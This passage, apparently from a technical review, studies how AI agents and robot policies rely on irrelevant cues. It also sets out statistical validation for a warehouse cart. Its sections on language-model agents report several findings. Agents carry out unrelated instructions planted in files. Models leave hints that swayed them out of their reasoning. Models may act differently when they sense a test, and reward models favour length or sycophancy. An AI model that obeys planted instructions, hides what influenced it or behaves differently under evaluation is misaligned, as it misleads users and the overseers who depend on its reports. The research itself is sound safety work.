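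BYOVLA changes a region only if it is irrelevant to the task and influences the policy's output. If a robot has to pick up a carrot, the method leaves the carrot alone because the policy should respond to it. The method edits a bowl in the background only if the policy responds to the bowl.

Hancock and colleagues tested the method on physical robots with policies that had learned from demonstrations. Distracting objects and backgrounds reduced success rates by up to 40%, but with the method, the policies performed nearly as well as they did without distractions.

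The method depends on correctly identifying what is irrelevant. If it misclassified an obstacle as background and erased it, the arm could hit something the policy would otherwise have avoided.

The losses on physical robots were much larger than the four points that *ΔWAM* lost to changed backgrounds in simulation. Simulation could underestimate the problem, but the difference could also come from the policies, which were two years apart, or from the distracting objects added in the physical tests. Running the same policy on matching simulated and physical scenes would show whether simulation itself makes the losses smaller.

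### Cars that brake for no visible reason

Field records cover conditions that a test designer might not think of, but investigators usually learn about an incident only after it has happened. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla cars that braked unexpectedly while controlling their own speed. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 vehicles. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, and its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 695,000 vehicles and about 25,900 reported incidents, excluding duplicates.

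Drivers typically described their cars slowing by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case without requiring action from Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

Many drivers reported the same behaviour under similar conditions, but the records do not show that shadows caused it, and NHTSA named no cause. Its reports also do not describe how Tesla trained the software, so the incidents cannot be attributed to a particular kind of training, whether by reward, imitation or prediction.

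To find out whether shadows matter, an investigator needs to know how common they were when the cars did not brake. The relative risk of unexpected braking is

$$\frac{P(\text{braking} \mid \text{shadow})}{P(\text{braking} \mid \text{no shadow})} = \frac{P(\text{shadow} \mid \text{braking})\,/\,P(\text{shadow})}{P(\text{no shadow} \mid \text{braking})\,/\,P(\text{no shadow})}.$$

Suppose shadows were present in 60% of incidents. If they were also present for 60% of the driving time with the system on, the ratio is 1, meaning incidents are equally frequent with and without shadows. If they were present for only 20% of that time, the ratio is 6, meaning incidents are six times as frequent with shadows. Complaints can provide a rough estimate of the percentage of incidents with shadows, but not the percentage of driving time. Even a ratio of 6 could be caused by something that accompanies shadows,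 such as bridges or low sun.

Complaint counts are also an unreliable measure of how often cars brake. NHTSA observed that complaints rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. Some of the data were also consistent with an effect from Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the braking. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, but several things had changed at once, and drivers may have become less likely to complain.

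An investigator with the car's sensor recordings and the software version it was running could test the suspicion by replaying the seconds before the braking. They would confirm that the software brakes again, then remove only the shadow and repeat the replay. As a control, they would instead remove a similar patch of ordinary road. If the braking stops only when the shadow is removed, the software was responding to the shadow. Complaint records alone are not enough for this experiment, because they contain the driver's description of the road and not the images the software received.

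## Evidence from language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent reads and writes text. Some of what it writes is a tool call, such as a web search or a short program. Other software runs the call and adds the result to the text the agent reads, and the agent continues. Agents that operate a computer may also receive screenshots.

For such an agent, the counterpart of ball 2 is a piece of content, such as a tag in front of a question, an instruction about the format of the answer, an advertising banner, or an unrelated document in the same folder. Text is much easier to edit than traffic, because a tester can delete one line and rerun the agent with every other character unchanged. It is harder to decide whether the line was irrelevant. An instruction about format should change how the agent writes its answer but not whether it searches the web, so the tester has to specify which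 decision the content should not affect. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester also has to compare rates over many runs.

### A tag that triggered web searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, gave a language model a search tool and a Python interpreter. They trained it by reward on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually call for a program. In each training run, they added one cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematics questions. The cue was a source label that looked like an entry in a web index, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

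The researchers then gave the agent new mathematics questions, each with and without the cue, and measured

$$\Delta\text{Search} = P(\text{search} \mid \text{question, cue}) - P(\text{search} \mid \text{question}).$$

This test uses the same paired comparison as the Pong test, but the action is a tool call. Some questions came from DeepMath, the source of the training questions, and others from GSM8K, a set of school problems that the agent had not trained on.

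| Cue | Test questions | Search rate, with / without cue | Difference | Accuracy, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 53.4% / 54.0% |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% / 1.8% | +7.7 | 56.4% / 57.8% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% / 1.2% | +20.1 | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 48.8% / 57.4% |
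| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 | 81.6% / 93.4% |

Agents trained on the same questions without a cue searched at most 1.8 points more often when the researchers added one, so the large differences came from training with the cue.

### Why the final answers hid the fault

With the web-index label, the search rate on GSM8K rose by 39.2 points while accuracy fell by only 1.4. An agent can run a pointless search, disregard the results and solve the problem anyway. In symbols, the chance of a correct answer to question $x$ is

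$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_T \pi(T \mid x)\,P(\text{correct} \mid x, T),$$

where $T$ is the tool the agent chooses. If every tool leads to a correct answer equally often, the choice of tool has no effect on accuracy. If the label did its damage only through the extra searches, each search lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 3.6 percentage points on average. A reward for the final answer gives the agent little reason to stop.

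Accuracy can also overstate a cue's effect on tool use. The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 11.8 points but raised searches by only 9.5 points. Even if every extra search had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the searches would not explain the whole drop, so the instruction probably also affected the answers in some other way. A tester therefore has to count tool calls to find out whether a cue affects the choice of tool.

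### The fault appeared only for the tool the agent had learned to use

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, planting cues that suggest programming, such as the opening line of a Python script, in the mathematics questions. They tested whether these cues triggered Python calls on factual questions. Training with the cues produced no clear increase in such calls.

During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The training algorithm makes eight attempts at each question and strengthens whatever the better attempts did. If attempts that use search do better, the agent becomes more likely to search when the contents of the prompt, including the label, are present. If attempts that use Python do no better than the rest, training does not build a habit of using Python that a cue could trigger.

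A further experiment swapped the cues. Programming cues in the factual questions raised searches on mathematics by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had learned to search well. Search cues in the mathematics questions produced no meaningful rise in Python calls. The shortcut therefore seems to appear only when the agent has learned to use the tool and the cue's meaning suits that tool. The evidence for the first condition is weak because it comes from comparing one tool that the agent learned to use with one that it did not, and the two differ in other ways. A more direct test would train the agent on easier mathematics until Python calls start to help, then repeat the experiment.

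The cue had an effect even when its link to the task was imperfect. When 80% of the training questions with the answer-format instruction were factual, the instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no effect.

To fix this, the researchers had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. This cut the effect of every cue on searches to 0.3 points or less without reducing accuracy on mathematics. The training set still contained no mathematics questions with cues, so the agent must have learned this from penalties on other questions. The mathematics results do not show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

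These experiments were small, with one model of 7 billion parameters, 30 training steps and one random seed per run. At 64 questions per step, the agent saw each question about twice. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the seed can affect which shortcut a network uses, so the ranking of the cues and the threshold between 70% and 80% might not hold if the experiments were repeated. The main result is more likely to hold, because all three search cues had the effect on both sets of questions. Because the data were synthetic, the experiments don't measure how often ordinary training data tie a meaningless cue to one tool this closely.

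### Reward models that favour an irrelevant feature

Yang and colleagues rewarded correct answers, but many language models learn from a reward model fitted to people's choices between two answers. If the reward model gives the answers scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)})$. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) describe in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* how the reward model can learn to score length or flattery if the preferred answers in the data also tend to be longer or to flatter the user.

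The agent's training then usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose two answers are equally good and were equally likely beforehand, but the reward model adds 0.5 for the longer one. With $\beta = 0.25$, the longer answer becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

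Length now affects the agent's reward, so it is relevant by the $Q^*$ definition. The tester therefore has to look for the fault in the reward model, for example by adding sentences that add no information to an answer and checking whether its score rises.

Ye and colleagues found that, across different answers, a standard reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and to some extent with tone and sycophancy. Their method, PRISM, penalises these correlations during training and brought all three close to zero. Agents trained with its scores also won more comparisons against GPT-4. But a correlation across different answers is weaker evidence than the padding test, because longer answers are sometimes better. On the hardest comparisons in a benchmark called RM-Bench, PRISM picked the right answer only 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, so something other than a simple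 correlation with those three features was still causing errors.

### Distractions on screens and in files

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, added 42 kinds of disturbance to 207 tasks on websites and phones. They tested seven agent systems, most of them running on the language model GPT-5.5. Each system tried each task three times with the disturbance and three times without, and passed if any of the three attempts succeeded. The pass rate fell for all seven, by 13.8% to 78.6% of its original value. The largest drop was on the phone tasks, where one system went from passing 14 of 35 to 3.

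Many of these disturbances were relevant to the task. For example, an incoming call interrupts it, and a misleading label gives false information. Timing disturbances lowered the pass rate by 35.3%, while purely visual ones lowered it by 16.0%, and some changes in colour and sharpness had almost no effect. The overall drop is therefore a poor measure of whether agents ignore harmless content.

Counting the best of three attempts also understates harm. If the chance of success on one attempt falls from 90% to 60%, the chance of at least one success in three falls only from 99.9% to 93.6%.

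Wu and colleagues also counted the edits needed to turn the agent's actions in the disturbed run into its actions in the clean run, and divided that count by the length of the clean run. The result averaged 0.81 even when both runs succeeded. Two clean runs would also differ somewhat, since the agents act partly at random. But the average was only 0.24 when the disturbance was an added shadow, so ordinary variation does not explain most of the 0.81 unless the shadow tasks were unusually predictable.

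*ENVS* (2026) describes a desktop test in which the interruptions are closer to irrelevant content. While the agent works, a simulated second user takes notes or opens folders in other programs. No interruption can make the task impossible, but a few cover or move the agent's window, so a tester would have to analyse those separately.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested agents that work by typing commands. They removed a necessary detail from the user's request and put it somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a file, next to a harmless but unrelated instruction. In one task, the user wanted to recover a database, and the extra instruction was to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. An agent would almost never create that file unprompted, so the tester does not need to subtract a chance rate, as they would for the coins in CoinRun.

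GPT-5.5 carried out the unrelated instruction in 73% of the runs that contained it, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 88% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 6%. Agents often did this while also finishing the user's task, so the completion rate again did not reveal the fault. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the instructions that had no connection with the task, but only 50% of those written to fit it.

Filtering the text before it reached the agent had the same drawback as masking the riverbanks in River Raid, because it also removed details the agent needed. One filter reduced how often the agent followed the unrelated instruction from 65% to 3%, but task completion fell from 36% to 1%.

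These results are about whether agents obey stray instructions. An agent that refuses one may still act differently because the instruction was present, and detecting that would require comparing its behavior with a run without it.

### The agent's own account

Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To check this reasoning, researchers add a hint that points to a particular answer, keep the cases where the model switches to that answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

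Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models. Across 10,276 switches, the share in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The share also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for an illicitly obtained answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer.

These rates depend heavily on the method. Young cites a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. Two ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

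Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models identically worded information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When the answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record the decision to follow it if the information had come from the tool call. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

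Models disclose even less in their final answers than in their reasoning. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) asked each model to end its answer by naming the information it had relied on. It then removed the user's suggestion and asked the question four more times. A suggestion counted as influential if the model had first given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. Repeating the question guards better against chance changes of answer than a single comparison does. Nine of eleven leading models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

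With those two rates, a tester can work out how much GPT-5.5's statement is worth. If the tester thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance the suggestion was influential, a statement crediting it raises that to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.55}{0.3 \times 0.55 + 0.7 \times 0.23} \approx 51\%,$$

and a statement that omits it lowers it only to 20%. Training can improve the statements. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on statements corrected by the removal test, and the average of their accuracy on influential and non-influential cases reached 85% to 90%, where guessing gives 50%. Training only on user suggestions made the models less accurate about other kinds of information.

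Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can be accurate but incomplete. They sampled many chains of thought for each question. One model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once in 16 samples, but extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false. But a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each sample is enough to reach about 90% in 16, so a tester who reads only one chain of thought could still find no mention of the hint most of the time. The lack of a mention is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored something, whether the chain of thought is false or only incomplete.

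A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to use a hint. If a hint gives the answer only after a calculation, the calculation tends to appear in the text. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that this earlier finding held across eleven models. A label that triggers a web search requires no calculation, so the result gives little reason to expect that written reasoning would reveal the fault that Yang and colleagues found.

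### When the agent recognises a test

Signs that a model is being tested are irrelevant to most tasks, but they can change what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can therefore mislead.

If the added content in a perturbation test looks artificial, the agent may respond because it suspects a test, and the tester may attribute the change to the content. A control can help separate the two. Yang and colleagues also trained agents without a cue, and these agents searched only 1.4 points more often when they saw the same odd label in front of GSM8K questions. The oddness of the label therefore explains little of the 39.2 points. If the tester cannot repeat an agent's training, adding a different label that looks equally artificial would serve a similar purpose.

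Gema and colleagues instead searched the reasoning for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. These signs were rare in most models, but in one they appeared in 14.1% of responses when the user's message explicitly stated a preference. Excluding responses with these signs barely changed the gap between user messages and tool results. However, this check misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down, and the hint experiments show that models leave much out of their written reasoning.

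The second distortion is harder to detect. If both versions look like a test, the agent may behave equally carefully in both, even though the irrelevant content would affect it in ordinary use. Repeating the same test would not help. A tester can reduce the risk by starting from recordings of real work and removing irrelevant content already in them, so that neither version contains anything written for the test.

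## Validation before use in safety-relevant settings

Suppose a warehouse plans to use driverless carts. Each cart has a greyscale camera, and its agent learned in a simulator to deliver goods quickly without hitting anyone. Every simulated worker wore a bright vest, so the agent may have learned to brake for people or only for vests. Its return in the simulator would be the same either way. The operator must decide whether the carts can share the aisles with visitors without vests.

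In a well-lit aisle, the vest makes no difference to what the cart should do, because hitting a person is equally bad with or without one. The vest is an irrelevant property of a relevant object, like the colour of the bricks in Breakout. In a dark aisle, however, the vest may be the only part of a person that the camera can detect. In that case, an agent that ignored it would be more dangerous.

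### From a claim to a decision

A validation procedure for the cart could have seven steps:

1. State the claim, including the object or property, the conditions, the decision it should not affect and the largest effect the operator will tolerate. For example: in lit aisles, removing a person's vest makes the cart fail to stop in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters.
2. List the other objects the agent might rely on, and rank them by the harm that reliance would cause.
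3. Use attribution to look for objects missing from the list.
4. Change each object in the simulator, starting with the most dangerous, and compare the agent's behaviour.
5. Prove that the object cannot affect the action where this is feasible, or remove the object from the agent's input.
6. Approve the agent, restrict its use or retrain it.
7. Repeat the tests after any retraining, and monitor the agent in use.

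The size of the effect that is tolerated should depend on the harm it could cause. If the carts meet 50 people without vests each day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means one failure every 200 days. That is probably too often if the agent is the only safeguard. If a separate laser scanner also stops the cart and misses 1 person in 100, both will fail together about once every 55 years, as long as their failures are independent. They may not be, since dark clothing could be hard for both the camera and the laser to detect.

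Testers should also order their tests by potential harm. They should test the vest before the poster, even if a saliency map highlights the poster more strongly, because a cart that brakes only for vests could kill someone, while one that slows down beside a poster wastes time.

How reliable an attribution method has to be depends on how the tester uses it. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies a similar principle to AI-based tools. A tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need approval if a safety-related activity relies on the output unchecked. By the same reasoning, a method that only suggests objects for further tests can raise some false alarms with little harm. If a tester instead rules out an object because the attribution map shows no reliance on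 it, the tester needs to know how often the method misses real reliance. Measuring this requires testing the method on agents with planted cues.

### Showing that an effect is small

The operator also wants to know whether repainting the floor markings would slow the carts. The agent loses one point per second, so on a delivery without accidents the return measures delivery time. The tester runs 20 pairs of simulated deliveries, with only the markings differing within each pair. With the new markings, deliveries take 3 seconds longer on average, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 10 seconds.

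An ordinary significance test gives $p \approx 0.20$, but this non-significant result does not show that the agent ignores the markings. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 seconds faster to 7.7 seconds slower. If the true delay were 3 seconds, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. A tester could therefore pass an agent by running too few deliveries.

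An equivalence test avoids this by putting the burden of proof on the claim that the effect is small. The tester first chooses a margin, say 2 seconds. The test then starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other, and the data have to rule out both possibilities. If $\bar d$ is the average difference over $n$ pairs and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the agent passes at the 5% level when

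$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n} > -2 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar d + 1.645\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n} < 2.$$

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. For small samples, a slightly larger number replaces 1.645. With the 20 pairs above, the interval runs from 0.9 seconds faster to 6.9 seconds slower, so the agent does not pass.

To plan the test, suppose that the markings truly have no effect and the tester wants a 90% chance of showing it. With margin $\Delta = 2$ and $\sigma = 10$, the required number of pairs is

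$$n = \left(\frac{\sigma\,(1.645 + 1.645)}{\Delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{10 \times 3.29}{2}\right)^2 \approx 271.$$

The first 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate, and the second comes from the 90% power, which leaves a 5% chance of missing the margin on each side. With 271 pairs, the confidence interval extends about 1 second either way, so the agent passes if the average difference is less than about 1 second.

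The number of pairs changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Situation | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Margin 2, true difference 0 | 271 |
| Margin 2, true difference 0, only delays count | 215 |
| Margin 2, true difference 1 | 857 |
| Margin 1, true difference 0 | 1,083 |
| Margin 2, true difference 0, unrelated deliveries instead of matched ones | 2,706 |

*Standard deviation of 10 for matched pairs, 5% error and 90% power. The last row assumes that matched deliveries have a correlation of 0.9.*

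The tester should set the margin before seeing the results, because someone who has seen them can always choose a margin wide enough to pass. A statistically significant difference can still fall within the margin. With 10,000 pairs and an average delay of half a second, for example, the tester can be confident both that the markings affect the cart and that their effect on average delivery time is within the margin.

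A policy can pass this test and still respond to the markings, because faster and slower deliveries can cancel out in the average. To test the policy itself, the tester can average the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with the old markings and with the new ones. This distance is never negative, so opposite effects cannot cancel, and the tester only has to show that the average is below an upper limit.

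### Rare failures need many trials

For the vest, an average is the wrong measure, because a single missed stop could kill someone. The tester instead counts the encounters in which the cart stops for a person with a vest but not for the same person without one. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no such case in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

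$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 encounters without a missed stop, the true rate of missed stops could still be about 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a missed stop. If the tester sees one missed stop in those 30,000, the limit rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and bringing it back down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,400 encounters in total, with no further missed stops. The tester should choose the number of encounters in advance, because someone who keeps adding encounters until the limit looks good enough will pass too many agents.

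A rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters is very different from a rate of 1 in 10,000 decisions. An agent that makes ten decisions per second makes 10,000 in less than 17 minutes.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of encounter the simulator generates, which may not include people who crouch. Deliberately adding difficult cases helps find failures, but the tester must then report those cases separately or reweight them to estimate how often failures would occur in ordinary use.

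### What counts as an independent trial

A tester might try to reach 30,000 trials by taking 1,000 frames from each of 30 simulated journeys. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so if the agent handles one correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly too. A standard correction divides the number of frames by

$$1 + (m - 1)r,$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per journey and $r$ is the correlation between results from the same journey. With $m = 1{,}000$ and $r = 0.1$, the divisor is about 101. The 30,000 frames are then worth roughly 300 independent trials, which supports a limit near 1% instead of 1 in 10,000. If no failures occur, the data cannot reveal $r$, so it is safer to take one randomly chosen moment from each journey or to count whole journeys.

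Even 30,000 separate journeys describe only one trained agent. To judge the training method, the tester needs several agents trained with different random seeds. Suppose the average delay caused by the new markings varies between agents with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. With $k$ agents and $n$ pairs of deliveries for each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{k} + \frac{10^2}{kn}}.$$

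For 5 agents and 271 pairs each, this is 1.37 seconds. Running ten times as many deliveries reduces it only to 1.34, while doubling the number of agents reduces it to 0.97. The worst agent may also matter more than the average. If all 5 agents pass a perfectly accurate test, up to 45% of agents trained in the same way could still have the fault, with 95% confidence. To reduce that limit to 5%, 59 agents must all pass. An operator that plans to use one fixed agent doesn't need to test that many and can instead test that agent thoroughly.

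Testing many objects creates a further problem. Suppose the tester runs a separate equivalence test for each of 20 objects, and every object has an effect exactly at the margin. Each test has a 5% chance of passing its object wrongly. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A simple correction divides the error rate by the number of objects, so each test uses 0.25% instead of 5%. This raises the number of pairs needed per object from 271 to 496 and roughly doubles the number of encounters needed for the test that counts missed stops.

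This correction is unnecessary if the tester claims only that all 20 effects are within their margins and approves the agent only if every test passes. If any effect is too large, its test has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the agent has at most a 5% chance of being approved. But requiring every test to pass also makes it harder for an agent that ignores all 20 objects to be approved. With 90% power per object, such an agent would pass every test only 12% of the time if the tests were independent. Raising that to 90% takes about 490 pairs per object.

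When the tester is only searching for objects that might influence the agent, wrongly flagging one does little harm, and a strict threshold could hide a real effect. The tester can use a loose threshold for the search and then test the flagged objects on new journeys. Reusing the same journeys would exaggerate the flagged objects' effects, because some of them stood out by chance.

### Retraining and monitoring

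A retrained agent may rely on different objects even if its average return barely changes, so the tester should repeat the full set of tests, including those for objects that the old agent ignored. If the developer trained the new agent on encounters that the old one failed, success in those encounters may only show that it has learned them. The tester also needs encounters that the new agent has not trained on. The tester should run the same tests after a change of camera or a change to the software that prepares the images, even if the network is unchanged.

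After approval, the operator needs to know whether the carts are still operating in the conditions they were tested in. In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks that a system be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within specified limits, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". For the carts, the monitor has to track the correlation that might have misled the agent, for example by recording how many people near the carts wear vests. Checking the range of each pixel would not be enough, because a person in a dark jacket produces ordinary pixel values.

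The same guidance calls for recordings that let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. The warehouse could use such recordings to detect the agent's reliance on the vests before it causes an accident. Each night, a program could run a perturbation test on that day's recorded images by darkening the vests, running the agent on the edited images and counting the decisions that changed. The recordings cannot show where the cart would have gone after a changed decision, so the tester would have to reproduce serious cases in the simulator.

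### What laws and standards ask for

The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems, a legal category that depends on their use, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the summary accompanying the European Commission's *Article 15* text, they should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults. A visitor without a vest is not an error, inconsistency or fault, so on a narrow reading a developer could satisfy the robustness requirement without testing for the shortcut. A broader reading would treat a cart that misses such visitors as insufficiently accurate for its purpose. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

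Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires that organisations using a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but it sets no test of whether an explanation describes the model accurately.

Neither article applies yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products.

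ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim of "the absence of unreasonable risk". According to an ISO draft of the document, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to be possible. The document instead helps developers build an assurance argument for each project, which links safety claims to the evidence for them. An annex lists "verifying feature selection" and "attention or saliency maps" among possible development measures, but it only offers guidance, so a manufacturer can follow the standard without using either.

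UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, takes a similar approach. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence, and the developer chooses the technology and justifies the pass marks. Under either standard, an assessor can ask why the developer believes a vehicle does not depend on irrelevant objects, but the developer has to propose the test.

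Under the EASA guidance, explanations for engineers and regulators should support several goals, including the "absence of unintended behaviours". Its illustrative list of methods for explaining individual outputs includes saliency maps, but the part on explanations for engineers sets no objective for checking that a map is accurate. A developer could therefore offer an unchecked map as evidence that the cart does not depend on the vest.

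For explanations shown to pilots and other users, EASA says that "the applicant should ensure the validity of the specified explanation". It suggests ways to meet each of the six preceding objectives, which cover matters such as clarity, detail and timing, but suggests none for validity. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes more broadly that EASA sets objectives for concepts such as the conditions in which a system may operate, but that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for achieving them.

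The 2024 guidance also leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue. EASA (2026) added it in the proposed next version, which was published in June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in aviation.

In 2021, American, Canadian and British medical regulators published ten non-binding principles as *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. Two of them closely match the faults in the X-ray models: developers should consider whether training and test data share patients, collection methods or sites, and test plans should account for possible confounding factors. A developer who followed both would have reason to test a pneumonia model at a new hospital and to check whether it responds to the markers on the images. The regulators' 2024 transparency principles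 encourage developers to explain a model's logic when that information is available, but as with the AI Act, the explanation would still need a separate check.

### A safety argument for one cart

Suppose the warehouse wants to approve one trained agent for lit aisles where some visitors have no vest. Its argument could run as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The vest should not affect braking in lit aisles | The simulator's rules and rewards, and the camera's images | The vest makes some people easier to see even in good light |
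| 2. The list includes every object on which reliance would be dangerous | Staff knowledge of hazards, and attribution maps | The maps miss a diffuse cue, or one that matters only in combination with another |
| 3. In the simulator, removing the vest causes a missed stop in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 independent pairs without a missed stop | The simulator leaves out people who crouch or carry large boxes |
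| 4. In selected recorded scenes, the vest's brightness cannot change the decision to brake | A run of the network for every possible brightness | Real vests have folds and reflective strips, and other scenes may differ |
| 5. The real cart behaves like the simulated one | 300 staged encounters with a dummy without a vest, and no missed stop | The real failure rate could still be about 1% |
| 6. The carts use the agent that passed the tests | A comparison of the software files | Someone later retrains the agent or replaces the camera |
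| 7. Conditions in the warehouse stay within those tested | Monitoring of light levels and clothing, and nightly tests on recordings | The monitor fails to detect the people whom the agent also misses |

Exhaustive testing proves the fourth claim for a vest of uniform brightness. The camera has 256 levels of grey, so 256 runs per scene cover every case. The proof holds only for those images and does not cover a vest with shadows across it. Attribution maps appear only under the second claim because they are used here to find objects to test.

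The fifth claim is the weakest. At 50 encounters a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean a missed stop every two days. Staging 30,000 real encounters at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, so evidence for the stricter limit has to come from the simulator.

The warehouse can test the simulator more efficiently by measuring stopping distances, because even a safe stop then provides information. Suppose it stages pairs of encounters, one with a vest and one without, and the differences in stopping distance have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. By the same formula as before, it needs about 44 pairs to show that the average difference is within 10 centimetres. If the simulator predicts the same distances, the third claim becomes more credible. However, 44 pairs would probably not include a rare missed stop.

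If the agent fails the simulated test, the operator can retrain it with people in varied clothing and repeat the test with new encounters. The operator could also add the laser scanner and recalculate the tolerated rate, or give every visitor a vest. With vests, the carts could operate even though they rely on them, but the warehouse would have to make sure that nobody enters the aisles without one.
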